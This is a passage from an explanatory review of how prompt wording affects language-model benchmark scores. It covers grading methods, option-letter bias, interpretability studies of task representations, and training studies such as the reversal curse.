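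The model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means both templates rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Each row uses the same models for both methods. The last column shows how often the result was the same under all 12 templates in a separate check, in which three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark.

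| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional rule | Rank correlation, grading model | Questions with the same result under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations, from 0.90 to 0.95, on the multiple-choice tests when the grading model scores the answers, but these figures include the three commercial models. Those models scored clearly above the open ones, at least on ARC-Challenge, and that gap makes the full set easier to rank consistently. Among the four open models alone, the order on GPQA still changed a good deal.

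For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, the grading model reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so newer models don't explain the improvement. The conventional rule had apparently missed many correct answers.

However, the two methods scored different outputs in the multiple-choice tests. One compared probabilities and the other graded written replies, so part of the improvement may come from letting the models write. *Look at the Text* (2024) similarly argues that the first token is an unreliable guide to what instruction-tuned models answer, and that these models are more robust when judged by their text. The MATH results suggest that a good conventional scoring rule can work as well as a grading model.

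The students' marks still changed with the template on 48% of the GPQA questions and 27% of questions overall. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but this conclusion fits the average scores better than the individual answers. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes, though some may be different guesses on hard questions.

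### Errors that a grading model adds

A grading model makes mistakes too. Hua and colleagues measured its agreement with the students using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 overall but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed less with one another. The choice of grader mattered in one case, where Gemini's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini graded its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

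Some graders are too lenient. In the multilingual MMLU test, a check by people showed that the grading model credited too many answers, so the researchers used pattern matching instead. Leniency can also hide real prompt sensitivity. If $m$ and $f$ are the same for two wordings, the formula above gives

$$r_1 - r_2 = (m - f)(s_1 - s_2)$$

A grader that accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 7, so low variation alone doesn't show that a model is robust. The students' marks make lenient grading an unlikely explanation for most of Hua and colleagues' results.

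Graders can also be too strict. *CompassVerifier* (2025), which presents a model trained for grading, lists a rule that an equivalent formula is wrong if it isn't in the required format. A grader that followed this rule would make the score depend on the form of the answer again, which grading for meaning was supposed to prevent.

Using a model only to extract the answer leaves less room for error. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a check of 100 extracted answers found one clear mistake and one doubtful case. In the clear mistake, the extractor missed that the model being tested had changed its answer partway through the reply. However, GPT-4o did most of the checking, and a person reviewed only 15 cases.

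The wording of the grader's instructions also matters. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 grading models 880 items with two versions of each instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They asked each version twice so they could subtract the inconsistency that occurs without rewording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the effect passed the threshold they had set for practical importance. The effect was largest when the models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

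Unlike the grader Hua and colleagues used, the grader in these tasks had no correct answer to compare with, so its decisions were probably less constrained. Evaluations also normally keep the grading instruction fixed, so this problem affects comparisons between studies more than comparisons between prompts within a study. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one reworded instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every grader look less consistent than it was.

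### Preferences for letters and positions

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a model may favour certain options regardless of their content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. LLaMA-30B normally scored 53.1% on MMLU, but 68.2% when every correct answer was option A and 41.2% when every correct answer was option D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9% when the correct answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

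Option A normally comes first, so a model that favours it may be responding to the letter or to the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A, C from first to last. A preference for the first position would then not favour any particular letter. They also removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer, which leaves only a preference for position.

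They calculated accuracy separately for each letter or position of the correct answer and took the standard deviation of these figures. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. This model therefore mainly preferred certain letters rather than certain positions.

The results for other models were less clear. LLaMA-30B still had a pronounced preference without the letters, and Llama-2-70B's imbalance increased slightly. For the open models, removing the letters also changed the scoring rule, because the experiment then compared the probabilities of full answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter in legal tests, but its models received only the options, without the questions, so they often had to guess.

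Answer letters still affect newer open models. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested 13 of them on questions made of random words, with an arbitrary option counted as correct. Guessing would give 25%, but no model averaged below 40%, and some scored over 95%. When the researchers moved the correct answer to a particular position, they also moved it there in the prompt's five worked examples, so the models could succeed by copying the pattern.

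Copying is a reasonable strategy when a question has no meaning, so this test alone doesn't show that copying affects ordinary questions. But Nowak and colleagues also replaced the letters with dashes on real benchmarks and matched the text of each reply to the closest option. The variance in accuracy when the correct answers moved fell to about a third of its previous value, with little loss of average accuracy.

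A preference for a letter is only one reason why an answer may change when the options are reordered. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separated it from general instability by asking each question once for every rotation of its options, so that every option appeared once under each letter. If a model always picks the same option, its answers are spread evenly over the letters. Only questions where it changes its choice can make the totals uneven, which gives

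$$\text{unevenness} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

The unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, and the skew is the same standard deviation calculated only for those questions. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 has an unevenness of 0.02, as does one with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.20. The first is unstable but has little preference for particular letters, while the second is fairly stable but strongly favours certain letters. Because the letters stay in their usual order, the skew doesn't show whether a model favours a letter or its position.

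Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models had much lower flip rates. Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, which suggests that many of them reflect uncertainty. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but partly by making answers consistently wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions that a model always got wrong rose by 6.2 points.

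Ok and colleagues also tested three recent commercial models on MMLU questions and detected no letter preference, although their test was conservative. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.6% of questions when the options were reordered and on 1.7% when the same question was simply repeated. The figures were 6.7% and 6.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 21.0% and 16.8% for GPT-6 Luna, the only model on which reordering had a detectable effect. Ku similarly found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on reasoning models' accuracy. In video reasoning, however, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) concludes that position bias is smaller in frontier models but has not disappeared.

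### Which findings the scoring explains

Scoring probably explains much of the variation between layouts in multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the answers, because a new layout can change which answer is most probable without changing what the model would have written. Sclar and colleagues used this kind of test for capital letters and spacing. Hua and colleagues did not repeat those tests with written answers, so it is unknown how much of the 76-point difference would remain. Hua and colleagues' method also suits instruction-tuned models better than base models, which may not write a clear answer.

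Copying positions from worked examples may explain some apparent token bias, such as Mistral Large's losses when the Bob example replaced the Linda one.

The explanation is weaker when models write their answers and the scoring program can easily parse them. Romanou and colleagues had their models write the answer letter, and every model still scored several points lower when words were damaged.

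Scoring explains least about errors in freely written solutions. A good grader should still mark a result wrong if larger numbers lead a model to a wrong total, or if a typo copied from the prompt stops its program from running. Hua and colleagues' own results include such errors. The students marked GPT-4.1-mini's MATH answers by comparing them with the correct ones, and on 32% of the questions the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Rigid scoring can't have caused these differences, but the wording of the instruction may not have caused them either, because the templates also contained different worked examples.

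## How the model represents the task inside

Scores can't always distinguish the graded version of the hypothesis from the lexical one, but with open models, researchers can gather more evidence by examining and changing the internal activity. If different wordings of a task produce the same activity, and this activity causes the model to do the task, the ability probably isn't tied to any one wording. If each wording relies on its own internal mechanism, the lexical version becomes more plausible.

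### Reading and copying a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer adds to a long list of numbers kept for every token, called the token's activation. Components called attention heads make part of this update, using information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in many of the experiments below, has 1,024 attention heads. The model computes the next token from the activation at the last token of the prompt, so researchers usually look there for information about the task.

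Researchers can interpret a head by reading its output as words. A model's final step turns an activation into a score for each vocabulary entry. In a method known as the logit lens, researchers apply this step to a single head's output and list the highest-scoring entries. If the list contains "city", "cities" and "town", the head is probably passing on information about cities.

The list doesn't show whether this information affects the answer. Activation patching tests that by copying activity from one run into another. Suppose the prompt is just "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. A researcher records the output of certain heads while the model names the capitals of other countries, averages the recordings, and substitutes the average for the same heads' output on "Japan:". If "Tokyo" becomes more probable, the average carries the information that the task is to name a capital. It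 can't have supplied the answer itself, because Tokyo wasn't the answer in any of the recorded runs.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to find the heads that carry the task when a prompt consists of examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson discovered such vectors at about the same time, according to Yin and Steinhardt (2025) in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* The procedure has four steps:

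1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples. A prompt like "Japan: Santiago; Chile: Tokyo; Egypt:" no longer shows clearly what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace the output of one head with its average from the first step, and measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes.
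4. Select the heads with the largest effects across many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector for that task.

For the head $h$ and the example above, the third step measures

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{Cairo} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}, h \text{ replaced}) - P(\text{Cairo} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If replacing a head raised the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 12%, the head's effect would be 7 percentage points. In GPT-J, an older model, the ten heads with the largest effects were mostly in the early and middle layers.

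When researchers add a function vector to the model's activity on a prompt without examples, the model often still does the task. So the model doesn't need the words that normally specify the task, as long as the right activity is present. But a vector obtained from examples might capture only how the model represents the task when a prompt contains examples.

### Different heads for instructions and examples

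Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extracted function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so in the second step they replaced it with text that didn't describe the task. The replacement was a sequence of tokens to which the model assigned a similar probability, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on 50 simple tasks.

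In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%, but they came mostly from different heads than the vectors built from examples. Davidson and colleagues found that the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Even four is about ten times what chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share 0.4 on average ($20 \times 20 / 1024$).

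The true overlap may be larger. The heads for instructions had smaller individual effects than the heads for examples, which suggests that more heads contribute and that a list of 20 omits many of them. The shared heads were mostly in later layers, where their outputs for instructions and examples also became more alike. The model may therefore reach a similar representation in two ways. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

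Adding both vectors at once usually improved accuracy more than adding either alone, possibly because the vectors contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger push in the right direction.

Another result supports the graded version. Base models follow instructions less well than instruction-tuned models, and their own instruction vectors were less effective. When Davidson and colleagues gave base models the vectors from their tuned counterparts, three of them became almost as accurate as the tuned models given the same vectors. The Llama-3.2 base models improved little or not at all. Where the transfer worked, the base model could evidently do the tasks but needed a stronger signal of which one to do, much as Olmo-3-7B needed the word "Okay" to start reasoning.

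The use of separate heads for examples and instructions is only weak evidence for the lexical version. Switching from examples to an instruction changes the prompt much more than a paraphrase does, and the model no longer has to infer the task, because the instruction states it. If the model succeeds with both, its ability doesn't depend on either format.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the word-recovery experiments, found more overlap in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They translated the output of attention heads into words and found that some heads produced words that name the task. They call these lexical task heads. The table gives examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they used for their main results.

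| Prompt | Head | Words in its output |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: | Layer 13, head 22 | reverse, opposite |

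The prompts with examples are better evidence that the model represents the task. The prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" doesn't contain the word "city", so when a head produces "cities" after it, the model must have worked out the category from the examples. A head that produces "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is" might just be repeating a word from the prompt.

Yang and colleagues studied 17 simple tasks, including naming capitals, finding antonyms, forming plurals and translating single words. For each task, they listed words that describe it. They counted a head as a lexical task head for instructions if its ten highest-scoring entries included at least one of these words on at least 10% of the instruction prompts. They applied the same rule separately to prompts with examples and compared the heads using only prompts the model answered correctly.

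On average, instructions and examples had 73% of these heads in common. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. However, the criterion is lenient, because a head can count as shared even if it names the task on only a tenth of the prompts of each kind.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activity, amplified it by various amounts, and patched it into prompts that contained only the item, such as "Japan:". Accuracy improved by a similar amount whether the activity came from examples or from any of several instructions. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect, although the two tasks share some heads. The signal therefore seems to be specific to the task but not to the kind of prompt.

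Patching these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. For tasks near the lower end, other parts of the model must account for most of the performance. The function-vector heads are likely candidates, since Yang and colleagues found that they are largely separate from the lexical task heads. This separation also explains why Yang and colleagues found much more sharing than Davidson and colleagues had. Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues selected them by the words in their output, so the two studies mostly examined different heads.

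### Why some prompts fail

The same heads may help explain why equivalent prompts get different results. Llama-3.1-8B could be four times as accurate at finding antonyms for the same set of words with one prompt as with another. Yang and colleagues found that prompts leading to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly, than prompts leading to wrong ones.

Adding examples to a prompt produced a similar pattern. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose along with the number of active task heads or the strength of their output. This is only a correlation, since the extra examples might improve accuracy in some other way while also activating these heads.

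A repair experiment gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the activity of the task heads with their average activity on successful prompts. When they made this signal strong enough, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. Accuracy on these prompts started at zero, so it could only rise, but a random disturbance would rarely produce the right city or antonym.

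They also identified "retrieval heads", whose output contains the answer instead of the task. For a question about Japan's capital, a task head might produce "cities" and a retrieval head "Tokyo". When the researchers strengthened the task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. The task heads thus seem to guide the retrieval heads to the right fact among those the model associates with Japan.

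### The Bluesmobile and competing tasks

In one task, the model had to name the company that makes a product. When the product was the Bluesmobile, a Dodge car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes answered with the title of the film. Yang and colleagues interpret this as free association that occurred because the signal for the intended task was too weak.

In another case, the prompt itself suggested a different task:

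> Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:

The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so "North Korea" could be either its producer or its country of origin. The first example fits only the producer, so a careful reader could work out what the prompt asks for. The model apparently gave too much weight to the second example.

Yang and colleagues compared ambiguous prompts, which contained this missile example, with prompts that used clear examples, such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts tended to activate fewer of the heads for naming a producer, and activated them less strongly. They activated the heads for naming a country more strongly. The model's ability to name producers was the same in both cases, but the ambiguous prompts also activated a competing task.

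The researchers repeated this with a task about numbers. The model saw example pairs with one number selected from each, and had to select a number from a new pair by the same rule. In the clear version, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, so the rule was to select the even number. In the ambiguous version, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, which also fit the rule of selecting the first number. The model selected the even number 94% of the time after the clear examples and never after the ambiguous ones.

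This contrast is less striking than it looks, because nothing in the ambiguous prompt favours the even number over the first one. A model that answers 1 for [1, 6] therefore hasn't made a mistake. Switching to the ambiguous examples removed information needed to identify the task, so it changed the prompt's meaning.

The words in the heads' output are also harder to interpret here. The heads for selecting the even number produced "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe a list of two numbers at least as well as they do evenness. But the ambiguous prompts also contained lists of two numbers and activated fewer of these heads, so the heads probably don't respond only to the length of the list.

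### How far this supports the graded version

The experiments suggest which mechanisms inside a model might correspond to the terms of the graded version. The strength of the task heads would largely determine $e$, the probability that the model takes up the task, and the retrieval heads would contribute to $a$, its success rate once it does. A poor prompt would then lower the score by giving a weak or mixed signal of the task, without damaging the model's ability to retrieve the answer.

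The repair experiment matters most because it distinguishes between failures that get the same score. When a stronger task signal fixed a failed prompt, the model still had the ability to answer. The wording hadn't cut it off from that ability, contrary to what the lexical version predicts. The prompts that stayed wrong are harder to interpret, because the model may not have known the answer, or the signal may have been missing something that these heads don't carry.

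But the experiments don't test what happens when the key words of an instruction change. Nearly all the instructions for a task used the same central term. For example, all six instructions for naming capitals contained the word "capital". Prompts with examples avoided such terms, but they also supplied other evidence of the task. A model might still fail to activate its task heads if an instruction described a capital in an unusual way.

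The tasks were also very simple. Most had answers of a word or two, and nearly all could be summed up in a single word like "opposite" or "country". It's unclear what a head would produce for a task that no single word describes, like the grocery problem with sales tax. Yang and colleagues did test three two-step tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is located. Activating the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

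They also used heads associated with the word "Python" to change which programming language the model wrote in. At a moderate strength, the model switched from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. In one published example, the model still wrote JavaScript at the normal strength, wrote Python at six times that strength, and only repeated the word "Python" at ten times. A successful repair at high strength may therefore show what the model can do under artificial conditions, not what it would do with a better prompt.

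The researchers chose which words counted as naming a task. To check their choice, they had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta write their own lists, which led to similar sets of heads. They also found such heads in other models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters, though none of these was as capable as the best commercial models.

### How a prompt changes the rest of the activity

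In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied how a new instruction changes the whole activation at the last token of the prompt. In one experiment, they gave models 1,920 short stories, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" They then looked for a single mathematical rule that would turn each story's activation under the first question into its activation under the second.

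They tried five kinds of rule. The simplest adds the same list of numbers to every activation, like adding a function vector. More complex rules also rotate or rescale the activations, mix their components freely, or apply a small neural network. In three language models and three models that also process images, the simplest rule accounted for the largest share of the change. The others made smaller contributions, mainly in the middle and later layers.

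Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave a model that processes images a photograph and the question "What is the capital of France?", and it answered "Paris". They then applied rules for changing the model's activations to turn this question into "How many people are in this image?" The simple rule, which adds the same list of numbers to each activation, made the model answer "two" for nearly all the photographs they show, even one with five people. The more complex rules produced mostly correct counts. Adding the same numbers was apparently enough to switch the model's task to counting people, but not to make its counts accurate.

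Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the change depends on the wording of the new question. They wrote three paraphrases of the question about emotion and worked out the rule from the paraphrases instead of the original. Then they checked how well it predicted the activations for the original question on other stories. Let $A$ be the activations under the question about topic, $B$ those under the original question about emotion, and $f$ the rule learned from a paraphrase. The score is

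$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert B - f(A) \rVert^2}{\lVert B - A \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the rule predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than leaving them unchanged. If the squared distance between $A$ and $B$ is 100 and the rule reduces it to 20, the score is 0.8.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rules learned from the paraphrases did almost as well as rules learned from the original question, except in the earliest layers. In the model that was given images and had to identify their artistic styles, the scores were close only in the later layers. The wording of an instruction therefore seems to matter most in the early layers, before the model has formed a representation of the task. Davidson and colleagues found a similar trend when they compared instructions with examples.

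This is the most direct evidence here about paraphrases, but it covers only two models, with one task and three paraphrases each. Cheng and Kriegeskorte show the results only as charts, and their test compares activations without checking whether the models' answers stayed the same.

### Knowledge in unfamiliar text

A model can represent the task well but the content poorly. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether models still distinguish true statements from false ones when the text looks unfamiliar. They tested ten open models on four datasets, including simple statements about cities and animals, and MMLU questions paired with right and wrong answers.

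They added typos or stray punctuation to the statements, reordered their words to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements. This flips whether a statement is true, but a model can still tell the true statements from the false ones.

The researchers measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is $e$ (about 2.718) raised to the average surprisal per token. An average surprisal of 2.5 nats, for example, gives a perplexity of about 12. Text that resembles the training data usually has a low perplexity. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the researchers confirmed that perplexity was closely related to how often similar word sequences occurred in that data.

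They then trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activation at the last token whether a statement was true. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version of a dataset, so a poor result can't just mean that a probe trained on clean text failed on typos. They also asked the models directly whether each statement was true, after showing them six examples.

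With Llama 3.1 8B, all these methods scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. Their scores fell as typos, punctuation or word order made the text less familiar. Haller and colleagues conclude that models judge whether a statement is true by its superficial resemblance to their training data, and that this probably contributes to unstable benchmark scores.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Haller and colleagues report standardised slopes for the decline, but some are below −1. A standardised slope with one predictor is normally a correlation, which can't go below −1, so they must use another scale. The slope for MMLU is −1.76 in one part of the paper and −0.53 in another, apparently for the same model and probe. The effect also varied between models. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 70B had a slope of −1.53, while Gemma-3 4B had a slope of −0.07, almost no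 decline.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain every result either. Translation into French or Spanish didn't measurably raise perplexity, but it made true and false statements harder to separate. Translation program errors may account for part of this. The rest suggests that some of the model's knowledge is easier to access in English. This is the study's best evidence for something like the lexical version, because translation replaces nearly all the words and is meant to keep the meaning. Negation, however, had almost no effect on one of the probes.

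The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, but it had answered them in their original form. So the comparison doesn't show that a model can answer an altered question correctly while its internal representation of the truth breaks down.

### Why the findings differ

The two lines of evidence conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the researchers changed different parts of the prompt. Yang and colleagues, like Cheng and Kriegeskorte, varied how the prompt conveyed the task but kept its content the same, such as the word "Japan" or the story about an emotion. Haller and colleagues changed the content itself. A model may represent the task of judging whether a statement is true and still have trouble recognising a misspelled city.

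The edits Haller and colleagues made also resemble the damage to words in Brittlebench, which lowered scores far more consistently than paraphrases did. They didn't test ordinary paraphrases within the same language, because it is hard to automatically generate ones that are unfamiliar but keep the meaning. We can therefore learn little from their results about a question clearly restated in other common words.

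Patching shows that certain activity in the model can change an answer, whereas a probe shows only whether information is easy to read from one place. If a probe does badly, the information may still be in the model, at another token or in a form the probe can't use.

Even so, the graded version needs to change to fit the results of Haller and colleagues. When the researchers asked the models directly, the prompt stated the task and gave six examples, so the models probably understood what to do. The models' judgments still got worse as the statements became less familiar. The wording must therefore affect $a$ as well as $e$, so $a(t)$ should become $a(t, w)$. This makes the graded version harder to test, because a low score could mean either that the model didn't take up the task or that it couldn't make sense of the content.

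Patching could help separate these causes. Researchers could take questions that a model gets wrong only when they contain typos, and copy in the task signal from the typo-free versions. If the answers improved, the typos had weakened that signal; otherwise, the model had more likely lost some of the content. None of these studies included that experiment.

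## How training ties an ability to words or frees it

The texts a model learns from partly determine how much it depends on wording. Researchers study this by training models on invented facts, so that they know every wording of those facts the model has seen.

### Facts learned from one text or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on these biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had already been trained on everyone's biography and on how to answer the questions, so it only had to combine the two. Its accuracy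 depended on how the biographies were written.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

A model trained on one biography of each person could reproduce the texts almost perfectly and answer nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning data, but it failed on questions about the other people. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. Changing the order of the sentences helped more than rewording them, so the fixed order seems to have been the bigger problem.

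Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out where the model stored the facts. They tried to predict a person's employer from the model's activity at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the predictions were right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where they were almost always right. When it had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, they were almost always right as soon as the model had read the person's name.

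The first model had apparently learned to produce the employer from everything that came before it, including the date of birth and the university. A question contains only the name, so those other details are missing. The exception, the date of birth, supports this explanation. It always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of the questions about it correctly but did poorly on the other facts.

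This is close to what the lexical version predicts. The fact is in the model, but only the original text brings it out, and even fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions doesn't help. However, the dependence can disappear without rewording the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in the training from the start, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although it had read only one biography of each person.

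These models were also small and were trained on almost nothing else. Ordinary training data describes well-known facts in many ways, so the problem should mainly affect rare facts. Even rare facts may benefit from varied wording elsewhere in the data, because including several versions of some people's biographies also improved the models' answers about people with only one.

### The reversal curse

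The order of information in a training text also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. In 30 of the facts, the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and in another 30, the description always came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly.

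| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, given a description that had always followed a name in training, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data.

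The experiment shows that the reversal curse is different from a failure to handle paraphrases. The model did well on test questions whose wording was not in the training data, as long as they kept the original order. The training paraphrases all kept that order too, and they didn't help with reversed questions. Reversing a question also changes its meaning and its answer. Asking who composed *Abyssal Melodies* and asking who Uriah Hawthorne is are different tasks, so the curse doesn't directly support the token-bound hypothesis.

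*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact correctly requires inverting the relation as well as swapping the two names. For example, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", with "mother" changed to "son".

Berglund and colleagues showed that the reversal curse may affect real knowledge. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got an answer for 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied in the other direction. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid giving information about private individuals. But base models from the Llama-1 family, which had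 no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues suspect that few texts mention the parent first, but they couldn't check this in the training data.

### Why reversal fails and when it works

Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the celebrity facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. With the whole training set in the prompt, the model reversed nearly all of them. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four names offered. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers in its training. Part of the failure therefore comes from a learned bias toward other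 answers, in addition to any missing link between the description and the right name.

The usual explanation for the missing link is that language models learn by predicting the next token. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" teaches a model to produce "Bob" after "Alice's husband", but never requires it to produce "Alice" after "Bob". In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues argue that this is an inherent failure of next-token prediction that larger models won't overcome. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also found that the training method matters. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%.

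Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what such training has to contain. Their training data included many facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. Ordinary next-token training gave reversal scores near zero. They then hid random parts of the sentences and trained models to restore them. Some were BERT-style models, which use the text on both sides of a gap, and others were next-token models, which were given the sentence with gaps and then had to produce it in full.

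| Invented facts | BERT-style model | Next-token model with gaps | Either model, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the training worked only if it sometimes required the model to produce the name that comes first in the sentence, which is the answer to the reversed question.

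Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably stored the two directions of each fact separately. The activity that produced "Bob" from "Alice" was very different from the activity that produced "Alice" from "Bob", and a linear probe found no consistent mapping from a fact to its reverse. The two directions could still be linked in a more complex way that a linear probe can't detect.

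In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the reversal curse is inherent in next-token prediction. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about who is married to whom. A one-billion-parameter model then reversed about 50% of the facts, up from almost none.

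Their explanation uses a simplified model with one layer, which adds a list of numbers for the person to a list for the relation. Let $h$ stand for "husband of". "Wife of" is the exact opposite, $-h$, and "name of" is zero. Training then teaches the model three things:

$$\text{Alice} + h \to \text{Bob}, \qquad \text{Alice} \to \text{Alice}, \qquad \text{Bob} \to \text{Bob}$$

If $X = \text{Alice} + h$ stands for "Alice's husband", the first two become $X \to \text{Bob}$ and $X - h \to \text{Alice}$. Both $X$ and Bob lead to the answer "Bob". Ma and colleagues prove that training extends what the model has learned about $X$ to Bob, so that $\text{Bob} - h$ leads to "Alice", which answers who Bob's wife is. Without the extra sentences, the model scores all possible wives equally.

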